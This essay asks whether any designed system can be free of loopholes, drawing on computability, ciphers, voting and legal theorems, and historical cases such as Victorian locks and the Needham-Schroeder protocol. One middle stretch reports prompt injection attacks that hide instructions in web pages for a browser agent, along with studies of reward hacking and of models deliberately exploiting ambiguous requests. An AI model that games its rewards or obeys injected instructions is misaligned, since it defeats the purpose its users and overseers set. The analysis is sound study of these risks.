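# Can any designed system be free of loopholes, and what does the answer imply for AI?

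## What the claim says and what would count as foolproof

A loophole is a way of using a system that its rules or construction allow but its designers' purpose does not. Tax codes, door locks, sports rulebooks and computer programs all have them. Engineers have long doubted that anyone can design a system without them. The doubt appears in an adage related to Murphy's law, "Nothing is foolproof to a sufficiently talented fool", and in Douglas Adams's joke in his novel *Mostly Harmless* that people who try to build something completely foolproof underestimate the ingenuity of complete fools. Some writers apply it to artificial intelligence and conclude that nobody can make an AI system safe. Whether that follows depends on which of several things the adage is taken to mean, and each calls for different evidence.

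The security technologist Bruce Schneier gives nearly the same definition in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), where a "hack" is something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. The "anticipated" condition is too strict, since a bank knows that a thief might guess a customer's PIN. Schneier also separates loopholes from mistakes. A typo in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income and brought bereaved families surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but no taxpayer could gain from it. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a loophole that let companies move profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. The corresponding term in software is "vulnerability", a defect that someone can use to break a security rule.

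A strongbox with two buttons can illustrate the other terms. It should open when both buttons are down and stay shut otherwise. That requirement is its specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. The buttons have four positions (neither down, left only, right only, both), and in each position the box either opens or stays shut, which makes 2^4 = 16 possible designs. Fourteen of them open in at least one position where they should not. One never opens, so it has no loophole but is useless. Only one meets the specification. The box's behaviour space, meaning all the inputs a system can receive and everything it can do in response, is small enough to list in full.

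A system is foolproof if it has no loopholes for any user or input within a stated range. The correct strongbox is foolproof against anyone who only presses buttons, but its specification doesn't cover attacks with a crowbar.

### Four claims in one saying

"Nothing is foolproof" can stand for any of these:

1. The record claim: every complex system so far has had a loophole.
2. The necessity claim: every possible system must have one.
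3. The patching claim: repairs never remove the last one.
4. The budget claim: someone with a realistic budget will always find one.

It is easy to slide down this list without noticing, but each claim can hold while the next one fails.

Suppose a workshop has made strongboxes for a century using only the fourteen leaky designs. The record claim is true of its boxes, but the necessity claim is false because a correct design exists that nobody has built. Another century of leaky boxes would be more evidence about the workshop, but it wouldn't make the unbuilt design any less sound.

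The necessity claim implies the patching claim if "every possible system" includes systems that someone has already repaired, but not if it covers only systems as first delivered. Suppose the box has a keypad, and every box has to leave the factory with a code that the maker chose. A dishonest employee can then open any new box, whatever its design, but the buyer can close that loophole by setting a private code. The patching claim can also be true when the necessity claim is false. If a perfect design exists but each repair opens a new hole, a workshop that only patches will never reach that design.

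If the code has thirty digits, anyone who happens to type the right ones gets in. Changing the code only changes which digits work, so the patching claim still holds. But the budget claim fails, because a machine that tried a billion codes a second would need about 32 trillion years to try them all. With three digits the budget claim holds, because a burglar who tried one code a second would get in within seventeen minutes.

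Published arguments do mix these up. Schneier begins from the observation that all computer software contains defects, which is the record claim, and ends with the statement that vulnerabilities "will always remain", which is at least the patching claim and probably the necessity claim. The bridge is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about formal mathematics that Schneier says he believes to be true more generally. (Vassilev (2025), of the US standards institute NIST, tries to turn a belief of this kind into a theorem about AI.)

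OpenAI treats two of the claims separately in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, which contains an AI agent that can click and type for the user. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. OpenAI concedes that this problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to raise the cost of an attack. It therefore more or less accepts the patching claim and contests the budget claim, which is a consistent position.

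### Careless users, adversaries and optimisers

A fool finds a loophole by accident, but the talented fool in the adage sounds more like someone looking for one. A defence against accidental discovery may do nothing against a deliberate search.

The clearest example of protection against accidental mistakes comes from Japanese factories. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, developed simple devices that either prevent a mistake or, as Grout and Downs put it in *A Brief Tutorial*, make it "obvious at a glance". Workers assembling a small switch, for example, often forgot to put in a spring. Shingo had them first place the two springs for each switch in a holder, so that a spring left there after assembly showed that the switch was missing one.

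Shingo at first used the term *baka-yoke*, "fool-proofing". Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024) reprints his account of why he dropped it. Around 1963, Arakawa Auto Body adopted a device that stopped workers from welding seat parts on backwards. A department head told a part-time employee that the "fool-proofing" was there because workers sometimes mixed up left-hand and right-hand parts. She burst into tears, asked whether she had really been such a fool, and stayed home the next day. Shingo changed the name to *poka-yoke*, "mistake-proofing", after the word for an inadvertent slip that anyone can make.

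The kinder name is also more accurate, because these devices rely on a worker who wants the right result and goes wrong in a few predictable ways, which a designer can list and block. They are much less effective when the worker doesn't want that result. Some hospitals have staff scan a bar code on each medicine and another on the patient's wristband, to check that the right patient gets the right drug and dose by the right route at the right time. Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround with 31 causes, according to the study protocol *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Staff stuck patients' bar codes to computer carts, or carried around several patients' medicines that they had already scanned. People can work around a device like this without any ill will, simply because it gets in the way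 of what they are trying to do.

An adversary is a person or program that searches for loopholes on purpose. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. A user who makes random typing errors will probably never trigger the failure. An adversary who has studied the program sends that input first, and then sends it to every other copy of the program, so the low failure rate is no protection. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls a machine that must survive random errors "Murphy's computer". He contrasts it with "Satan's computer", Anderson's phrase for a machine on which an intelligent enemy repeatedly causes the worst failure at the worst moment. A defence against enemies does not protect careless users from their own mistakes. The thirty-digit code keeps burglars out, but an owner who cannot remember it may well write it on the lid.

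An optimiser is a process that searches for whatever scores highest, so it can find loopholes without intending to. Schneier's essay for the Belfer Center describes a programmer who, in 2018, wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture and trained it with a reward for not hitting its bumper sensors. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar surprises from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures through repeated variation and selection. Evolution has no foresight or intentions, yet it often met a request literally in a way that the researcher had not imagined. The usual cause was a numerical score that seemed to capture the goal but left part of it out.

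In AI, exploiting a loophole is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that a reward specifies the objective only in part, so training reinforces a shortcut that earns the reward as much as a real solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A rate of zero on one set of tasks is weak evidence about other tasks, but it counts against the idea that every optimiser will take every available shortcut.

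Most defences against adversaries keep people out or deter them. Neither approach would have helped with the vacuum, which was already inside the house, had permission to drive in any direction and broke no rule. Fixing the problem required a better score or another sensor. Conversely, an optimiser finds only the loopholes that improve its score, so a system that showed no problems in training may still be exploited by a person who wants something the score never measured.

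The categories overlap. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the company's browser agent, so the model was both an optimiser and an adversary. It produced attack strategies that the company's human testing had not found. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were told to keep as many items as possible, such as gold rings, while complying with a user who asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single item in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate multiple-choice test, it answered every time that the user wanted more than one, so it had not misunderstood the request. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* recommends approaching AI with habits close to those of computer security, because the worry is a system that finds "unforeseen clever ways to optimize".

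Designers who expect more than one kind of loophole finder often rely on defence in depth, which means using several protective layers, each of which should stop what the others miss. In an AI system, some of these layers are safeguards, which are filters, rules or trained refusals meant to stop the system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions.

### Counting the cases

The strongbox has four situations because it has two buttons, and every further yes/no input doubles the number. *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) gives the example of a washing machine with one sensor for the weight of the load and one for the dirtiness of the water. It also has four situations, so there are sixteen possible patterns of success and failure, and only one of these patterns is success in every situation. In general, n yes/no sensors give 2^n situations and 2^(2^n)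 patterns. Twenty sensors give 1,048,576 situations, and the number of patterns has more than 315,000 digits. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the paper gives 10^28854 possible versions. If anything, that is too low, because it allows each pixel only 768 values. A full-colour pixel can take 256^3 values, so the total is about 10^72247.

The number of possible texts grows just as fast. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, which is only a page or two. Pairing each text with every possible reply of the same length gives a behaviour space of 10^10000 entries. A tester who had checked a trillion texts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30. Nobody fixes the list of inputs to a browser agent beforehand. OpenAI describes "an effectively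 unbounded surface area" of emails, calendar invites, shared documents and arbitrary web pages.

Haug and colleagues find these numbers especially troubling for general AI, but their own analysis contains several reasons to discount them. If the action that each sensor triggers is independent of the others, a tester can check the sensors one at a time. The number of checks then grows as 2n instead of 2^n, so twenty sensors need 40 checks instead of about a million, though surroundings such as room temperature still multiply the cases. Most of the possible pictures are random noise that no camera is likely to record. An expert who knows which detergent washes worst can test the machine with only that one.

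The detergent shortcut has the widest reach, because a single case there stands in for all the others. A proof does the same on a much larger scale. For example, the sum of any two even numbers is even, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). That one line covers infinitely many cases without anyone having to try them. A worst-case guarantee is a promise that holds for every permitted input, including the least favourable one. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. Theorems show that no method can determine for every program whether it meets its specification, but, as CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out, the programs people care about are not arbitrary.

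Ordinary websites already use a guarantee of this kind. Many store their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed commands into web forms and got the database to run them. Where programmers use parameterised queries, they prevent this by keeping the command separate from whatever the visitor types. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the database engine can then never treat the typed text as an instruction, "regardless of the input". The guarantee covers only this kind of loophole, but it holds for any text a visitor could type.

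A language model has no such partition. It receives its instructions and any outside material as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, which is why David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never go away the way SQL injection largely has. The database and the model both accept an unlimited range of inputs, so the difference in what anyone can guarantee about them must come from how they are built.

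## Theorems about loopholes in programs, ciphers, elections and laws

Past failures cannot prove that every designed system must have loopholes, but a theorem could. People who say that nothing is foolproof sometimes cite theorems, mostly from logic and the study of voting. A few of these rule out a loophole-free design under stated conditions. The most famous ones, about computer programs, rule out something else, and a theorem about ciphers proves that a perfect design exists.

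### Programs

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can do this correctly in every case. If somebody had written such a program, called Halts, somebody else could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. It then loops for ever if Halts outputs yes, and stops if Halts outputs no. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever Halts predicts it will do. Halts is wrong in this case, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

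Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no checking program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a certain password. To find out whether a program P stops on some input, one could write a new program that runs P on that input, discards anything P prints, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when P stops, so the checker would have solved the halting problem. Meeting a specification is usually a property of this kind, and in those cases no checker can decide for every program whether it meets the specification.

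Both theorems concern a single procedure that has to be right about every program, so it can still be possible to prove how an individual program behaves. For example, suppose a program takes a whole number, subtracts one until it reaches zero, and then stops. The number falls by one on each pass, so it must eventually reach zero, and the program stops for every starting number. Such a proof isn't always available. A program could search for a contradiction in the usual axioms of mathematics and stop if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it will run for ever, but Gödel's work implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. Lift controllers and payment systems don't have to run such a search.

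A programmer who wants a proof can also avoid the hard cases. In a language where every loop must have a limit fixed before it begins, every program stops. Such a language can't express every computation, but it can express most everyday ones. Linux takes a similar approach to small programs that users load into its core, or kernel. It first checks each one and rejects any that it cannot show will finish and keep to permitted memory, so it also rejects some harmless ones. People have even written an entire operating-system kernel with a proof that it meets its specification.

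A post on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI safety, drew a much stronger conclusion from the halting problem under the heading *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*. Its author had worked in software security for many years. A commenter replied that a checker can answer "secure", "insecure" for a stated reason, or "uncertain", in which case the programmer should rewrite the program. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the checker can answer "uncertain" in hard cases. Even a very good checker will give that answer for some correct programs, but a programmer can often replace such a program with one that does the same job and passes.

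The post's author agreed and narrowed the claim. Nobody can build a reliable checker for arbitrary specifications. But if people can formally define the properties that matter, it is probably possible, though very hard, to design systems whose properties a program can check.

That last condition matters a lot. The commenter had spent time on how to prove that a program leaks no information through side channels, such as its response time, and "got mostly nowhere". This was after the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that let one program infer another's secrets from timing. A proof can be correct and still not rule out such leaks if its specification omits time.

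### Ciphers

In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that a cipher called the one-time pad has perfect secrecy. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a list of random digits as long as the message. The sender adds each digit of the key to the matching digit of the message and drops any tens. If the message is 471 and the key is 856, the sender transmits 227. The receiver subtracts the key in the same way and gets 471 back.

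Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts 227. For every possible message, exactly one key would have produced it, such as 856 if the message was 471 or 327 if it was 900. The sender picked the key at random from a thousand possibilities, so the chance of seeing 227 was 1 in 1,000 whatever the message was. Seeing it is therefore no evidence for one message over another. In symbols, P(c | m) = 10^-n for every n-digit message m and transmission c, so Bayes' rule gives P(m | c) = P(m). The eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length.

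This is stronger protection than a thirty-digit code gives a strongbox, which a burglar with enough time could open by trying every code. An eavesdropper who tries every key on 227 gets all thousand possible messages and cannot tell which is right. Both the necessity claim and the budget claim are false for this one purpose, as long as the assumptions hold.

Shannon proved that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, which is why most modern systems use shorter keys and rely on the difficulty of finding them. The sender must also never use a key twice. Suppose the sender encrypts 471 as 227, then uses the same key to encrypt 305 as 151. Subtracting the second transmission from the first, digit by digit and modulo 10, gives 176, the same result as subtracting the second message from the first, because the key cancels out. Anyone who has both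 transmissions and correctly guesses one message can therefore read the other, while a wrong guess usually produces nonsense.

Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers used this kind of cipher during the Second World War. They turned words into numbers with a codebook and then added digits from printed pads. In early 1942, the Soviet organisation that made the pads printed duplicates of about 35,000 pages and bound the copies into different pads. US Army codebreakers began studying the traffic in February 1943, in a project later called Venona, and found signs of the duplication later that year. They still had to reconstruct the codebooks, and the project ran until 1980. Out of hundreds of thousands of messages, they read about 3,000, many only in part. These messages helped identify the atomic spies Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg.

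Shannon's theorem was true, but the pads did not satisfy its assumption. The clerks who encrypted the messages may have used each page once and then destroyed it, as instructed, but they had no way of knowing that a clerk in another office had the same page.

The theorem also covers only secrecy. An enemy who knows neither the key nor the message can intercept 227, add five to the first digit and forward 727, which the receiver will decrypt as 971 instead of 471. Cryptographers have other methods for detecting tampering, some with proofs of their own, but a specification that covers only eavesdropping gives no protection against forgery.

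### Elections

A voter who submits a false ranking of the candidates to get a better result is using a loophole. The rules count whatever ranking the voter submits, but their purpose is to combine what people really want. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to any rule that takes a ranking from each voter and picks a single winner without chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates can win, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or in some situation a voter can do better by lying.

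A small example comes from the law professor Leo Katz, and the legal scholar John Danaher retells it in *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (2018). A law faculty wants to fine professors who are late in marking exams. It contains three equally large groups, and nothing changes if each group shrinks to one person:

| Professor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | €1,000 a day | €100 a day | No fine |
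| Moderate | €100 a day | No fine | €1,000 a day |
| Conservative | No fine | €1,000 a day | €100 a day |

The three voters first choose which fine to propose, then vote on whether to adopt it. If everyone votes honestly, €1,000 beats €100 by two votes to one but then loses to no fine by the same margin, which is the Radical's worst outcome. If the Radical instead pretends to prefer the smaller fine, €100 wins both rounds by two votes to one, and the Radical gets their second choice instead of their third.

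In Katz's story, the faculty was originally going to vote only on the €100 fine, which would have passed. The worst procrastinator proposed raising it to €1,000, knowing that the larger fine would win the first vote and fail in the second. Politicians call this a killer amendment. It exploits the procedure without any lying about preferences, so it is a different loophole from the one in the theorem.

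Some voting rules fall outside the conditions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and give voters no reason to lie. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. If the options lie along a line, such as possible tax rates, and each voter likes a rate less the further it is from their ideal, the group can adopt the median of the rates that voters state. A voter whose ideal is above the median can change it only by stating a rate below it, which moves the result further from their ideal. Electing the first choice on one randomly drawn ballot also removes any reason to lie, but few people would want to choose a government that way.

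The theorem guarantees that an opportunity exists in some situation, but not that such situations are common or that voters will recognise them. The Radical, for example, had to know how the other two would vote. For some voting rules, computer scientists have proved that finding a successful lie can be computationally intractable in the worst case, though it may be much easier in typical elections. So for elections of this type, the necessity claim is true, but the budget claim is still open.

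### Laws

The usual explanation of legal loopholes is that a rule's wording fits its purpose imperfectly. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". He said it arises because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases that never occurred to them. Hart added that lawmakers could settle everything in advance in a world with a finite number of features where people knew every combination, and the strongbox with two buttons is such a world.

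Katz thinks this account is mostly wrong. *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) argues that most loopholes have nothing to do with rules that are too broad or too narrow, and *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* gives some counterexamples. Jews who may not turn on a light on the Sabbath have hired gentiles to do it, presumably without thinking that God had worded the commandment carelessly. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the trade union Solidarity by going for a walk during the official news broadcast with their hats on backwards. The government wasn't constrained by the rule of law, but it still didn't know how to stop them. The Polish case isn't very convincing, because a government that bans protests but doesn't foresee this form of protest is a good example of Hart's problem. The religious case is harder to explain as a drafting error.

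Katz argues in *The Real Reason for Loopholes* that loopholes are the legal equivalent of killer amendments. Most legal doctrines weigh several principles against each other, much as an election combines the preferences of several voters. Katz appeals to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, by which, when there are at least three options, the only methods of combining people's rankings that meet a short list of reasonable conditions are those in which one person's ranking always prevails. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

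Self-defence is the main example. Someone under deadly attack who can escape safely must often do so, but someone who can't escape may kill the attacker. A person who wants to kill an enemy can therefore arrange to be attacked somewhere with no way out. Similarly, a visitor from a dictatorship can gain a claim to asylum by publicly criticising its government, because the visitor can then no longer return and live there in peace.

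Katz and the economist Alvaro Sandroni later replaced the analogy with theorems. Their model treats the law as a function that takes a person's finite set of options and returns the legal ones, always at least one. They illustrate it with the defence of duress in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes* (2016), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 2017. Let R stand for helping to rob a bank, B for suffering severe burns, and M for losing a manuscript after years of work on it.

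- Between R and B, both are legal. Someone whom a gang threatens with burns may help with the robbery.
- Between B and M, both are legal. People may run into a burning house to save their own papers.
- Between R and M, only M is legal. A threat to a manuscript does not excuse a robbery.

No single ranking of the three options can produce this pattern. If the law always permitted exactly the highest-ranked options available, R would have to tie with B, and B with M. R would then tie with M, but the law forbids R when the alternative is M.

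The Legal Cycling Theorem states that, when there are at least three options, a legal system avoids cycles if and only if it follows a single ranking of this kind. In a cycle, a law-abiding person with consistent preferences chooses in a circle. Someone who prefers R to B and B to M will choose R over B and B over M, but must choose M over R. Katz and Sandroni describe how to exploit this. The manuscript's writer borrows from a loan shark to pay off the gang, can't repay the loan, and then commits a crime when the loan shark threatens violence. The manuscript is safe, and duress now excuses the crime. In practice this might fail, because the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, denies the defence to people who recklessly put themselves in a position where duress was likely.

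In *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2023), Katz and Sandroni (2022) study two manoeuvres that require no lying or lawbreaking. In manipulation by contraction, a person makes an illegal option legal by giving up other options, while keeping at least one that was already legal. Removing the escape route in self-defence is an example. In manipulation by expansion, a person makes an illegal option legal by adding options.

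In their example of expansion, an owner sells the same plot of land three times. The first buyer never records the purchase. The second knows about the first sale but records anyway. The third knows nothing of the first sale and records last. The first buyer beats the second, who acted in bad faith, the second beats the third, who recorded later, and the third beats the first, who never recorded. If the first buyer would win a case involving all three but is facing only the third, the first buyer can win by bringing in the second.

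A legal system resists both manoeuvres if and only if it follows a single ranking. This is the Manipulation Theorem, which restates a result Amartya Sen proved in 1971. In the duress case, the only question is whether R is legal when R, B and M are all available. If it is illegal, removing M makes it legal. If it is legal, somebody who has only R and M can make R legal by adding B. The lawmaker can prevent either manoeuvre but not both.

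One could give up the pattern itself. The argument for keeping it rests on two principles. People should be free to choose between outcomes that affect only themselves, and what the law requires them to do for others should depend on how much they would have to sacrifice. A single ranking violates at least one of these principles, because it lets people choose only between options it ranks equally. If it lets people choose freely between suffering burns and losing their own manuscript, it has to treat the threat of either as an equally good or equally bad reason for helping to rob a bank.

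Katz and Sandroni also show that doctrines can cause problems together even if they cause none separately. In an example from their earlier paper, a doctor has three patients with equally serious injuries: an officer and a passenger from the same boat, and an officer from another ship. One doctrine puts passengers before the officers who owe them a duty of care, and another lets the doctor choose freely between patients who have no such relationship. Each doctrine fits a single ranking on its own, but together they repeat the duress pattern. The doctor must treat the passenger before the officer from the same boat, but may treat the other officer before or after either of them.

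The general result assumes at least three options, at least two doctrines and doctrinal unanimity, which means that the law follows the doctrines that apply to a case whenever they all agree. Under these conditions, no method of combining doctrines can guarantee a legal system that is not open to both contraction and expansion. Some sets of doctrines do combine safely, such as those that all derive from the same ranking. Cycles also don't always result from clumsy lawmaking. *The Law-Decision Game* (Feddersen, Katz and Sandroni, 2024) models a fully rational lawmaker who anticipates how people will respond. The best available law can still lead to cyclic choices when the lawmaker and the citizen disagree in a particular way and even the maximum penalty deters only some actions.

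#### Rules against evasion

Legislators often respond to a loophole with a rule against exploiting it. For example, a law might keep it illegal to kill an attacker if the killer earlier had an escape route and closed it. The killer can then plan further ahead and choose a meeting place that never had one. If the law is extended to cover that choice, the killer can plan earlier still. Debtors plan ahead in a similar way, because bankruptcy law can undo transfers made to favoured creditors shortly before a bankruptcy, but often not those made far enough in advance.

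Katz and Sandroni's Anti-Evasion Proposition states that nobody can evade a law if and only if it is strict, meaning that each option is always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives and however they came about. Under such a law, killing would be either always legal or never legal. In their example, a criminal demands that a victim open a safe and threatens to reveal embarrassing secrets. The victim destroys the key, and the criminal turns violent. Deadly force was not a permissible response to the original threat, so a law that nobody can evade would still forbid it, however badly the criminal is about to hurt the victim.

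The proof takes only a few lines because it defines evasion broadly, as any case in which an earlier choice makes a forbidden act legal, whatever the reason for that choice. A hiker who gets lost in a storm and breaks into a cabin for food has "evaded" the law against burglary in this sense, because breaking in would have been illegal if the hiker had stayed at home with food. But the necessity defence exists for people like this hiker, and a loophole has to defeat the purpose of the rule, not merely change what is legal. The proposition therefore shows that people can arrange their circumstances to their advantage under any law that takes circumstances into account, but not that courts can never tell the hiker from somebody who got lost on purpose.

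Katz and Sandroni would reply that a rule's purpose may be hard to identify. If the first buyer of the land wins whenever all three buyers are in court, it isn't clear what principle should stop that buyer from bringing in the second. This is a fair point about the land case, where the law's priorities are circular, but it is much weaker for contrived self-defence, where most people have little doubt about the rule's purpose.

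#### What the reviewers said

Most of the published criticism concerns Katz's book *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011), which came out before the theorems. Ferzan's 2012 review, which has the same title, defends the usual account of loopholes. On Ferzan's view, the duty to retreat is part of a broader moral principle that innocent people may kill only when they have to. Someone who deliberately creates that necessity obeys the rule's wording but defeats the principle. The usual account explains loopholes by this gap between a rule's wording and its purpose, and Katz wanted to replace that explanation. The theorems show that removing an option can change what is legal, but they don't really explain why this is sometimes an abuse, which is Ferzan's point.

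Levmore, in *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, points out that a group of voters may be unable to avoid inconsistency, but a single decision-maker could give each option a number of points. In *Why Is Law Perverse?*, the economist Robin Hanson makes the related objection that a weighted average of people's utilities ranks options consistently, and if it breaks one of Arrow's conditions, that is a reason to doubt the condition. Hanson also notes that people use several criteria for almost every decision, so using several criteria can't explain why law seems more perverse than other things.

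Katz and Sandroni's theorems show that a points system would be consistent, but the law would have to forbid every option that scored even slightly less than the best one. A more relaxed version might permit anything within one point of the best. If losing the manuscript scores 3, suffering burns 2 and helping with the robbery 1, this version reproduces the duress pattern exactly. It also prevents manipulation by expansion, since adding options can only raise the standard that the others have to meet. But manipulation by contraction still works. The robbery is illegal when all three options are available and becomes legal when losing the manuscript is no longer possible, because it is then within one point of the best remaining option.

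Levmore also worries that the theory explains too much. If combining principles causes so much trouble, it is puzzling that any law is straightforward. Katz suggests that the law prefers either/or categories, which Levmore interprets as a way of hiding paradoxes. But courts have moved away from such categories in accident cases. They used to deny all compensation to victims who had been careless themselves, and most now reduce it in proportion to the victim's share of the blame.

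Huang (2013), in *Book Review*, objects that Katz's book never explains exactly how Arrow's theorem relates to loopholes. The later papers largely fill this gap, mostly by using Sen's work on choice instead of Arrow's theorem. Huang also rejects Katz's conclusion that lawyers who exploit loopholes deserve no criticism. Even if some loophole must exist, a lawyer still decides whether to use a particular one for a particular client.

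### Sorting the results

| Result | What it establishes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | There is no general test for loopholes | One procedure must classify every program correctly |
| Shannon's theorem | A loophole-free system exists | The key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused, and only secrecy matters |
| Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem | No loophole-free system exists | At least three possible winners, any ranking allowed, no chance and no dictator |
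| Katz and Sandroni's theorems | No law that respects both principles resists every manoeuvre | People keep some free choices, and their duties to others depend on the cost to themselves |

The table leaves out Hart's open texture because it is an argument about human foresight, not a theorem. It gives good reason to expect gaps in rules for an open-ended world, but it doesn't prove that every rulebook has gaps.

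The results about elections and laws come closest to the adage, and in both cases the loophole comes from something people want the system to do. A voting rule has to respond to what voters report, even though they can lie, and a humane criminal law has to respond to people's circumstances, even though they can arrange them. The theorems don't apply to dictatorship or strict law because, like the strongbox that never opens, neither responds in this way. The one-time pad avoids a loophole and is still useful, because a cipher can hide a message from an eavesdropper without responding to anything the eavesdropper does.

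## Case histories of designs that were thought safe

Theorems establish what is possible under stated conditions, but people who say that nothing is foolproof are usually thinking of a few famous failures. For each one, this section describes what the makers promised, what they assumed, what broke, and what changed afterwards. Some of the designs failed to do what their makers promised, while at least one arguably did what was promised but failed at something else.

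### The Bramah and Chubb locks

For decades, the London locksmiths Bramah & Co. displayed a lock in their shop window with a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to pick it. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) reports that only one person tried before 1851, and he failed after a week. The rival firm Chubb sold a "detector" lock that froze if someone tampered with it, which alerted the owner (Linda Hall Library). A newspaper report reprinted in the magazine *Cabinet* (2006) called the two makes "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar".

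British experts knew two ways to pick a lock. A thief could reach past its fixed guards with a hooked tool, or press wax against the guards and cut a key to match. The new locks had moving parts that defeated both methods. Alfred Hobbs, an American lock-maker's representative who came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851, instead put pressure on the bolt and moved the parts one at a time until each reached the position that would free it. A lock with six levers and ten possible heights for each has a million combinations, but someone who can find the right height for each lever separately needs at most sixty tries.

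Hobbs opened the Chubb lock within half an hour, though Chubb disputed the result. The Bramah lock took him 51 hours over 16 days, during which he had the lock to himself and kept an instrument in the keyhole. Bramah & Co. objected that only an "experimentalist" could enjoy such conditions, and the record of real burglaries supports them. The safe-maker George Price looked for cases of thieves picking good modern locks and found none. About ten years later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found two such cases. The thieves who stole gold from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 copied the keys to its Chubb locks, and the gang that robbed a jeweller in Cornhill in 1865 forced the safe open with metal wedges.

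Lock-makers responded to Hobbs by adding revolving guards over the keyhole and false notches inside. Churchill argues that the contests may have made security worse in one respect, because they kept the firms focused on locks while burglars were learning to break safes.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

Two computers on a network need a way to confirm each other's identity. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several protocols, or fixed sequences of messages, for this purpose. In the best-known one, each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to that user, and a secret key, which is the only means of decrypting it. If Alice and Bob already have each other's public keys, they need three messages:

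1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number with a random number of his own, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, so when she gets it back she can conclude that Bob is there, and Bob can reason the same way about Alice. Needham and Schroeder assumed that nobody could break the encryption, but that an intruder could copy, alter, replay or forge messages anywhere on the network.

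Gavin Lowe published an attack 17 years later. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user. Charlie decrypts her first message, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, posing as Alice. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Charlie can't read it, but he forwards it to her. Alice takes it for Charlie's own reply, decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Charlie, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, and Charlie didn't have to break any encryption.

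In the repaired protocol, Bob includes his name in the second message. Alice expects Charlie's name there, so she rejects the forwarded message. Lowe used a program to search every sequence of events in a small system with one honest user on each side (*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*). The search found the attack on the original protocol and none on the repaired one. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved that the repaired protocol resists active attacks if programmers build it from provably secure encryption methods. This is evidence against the patching claim, because one small change closed the loophole permanently under the stated assumptions.

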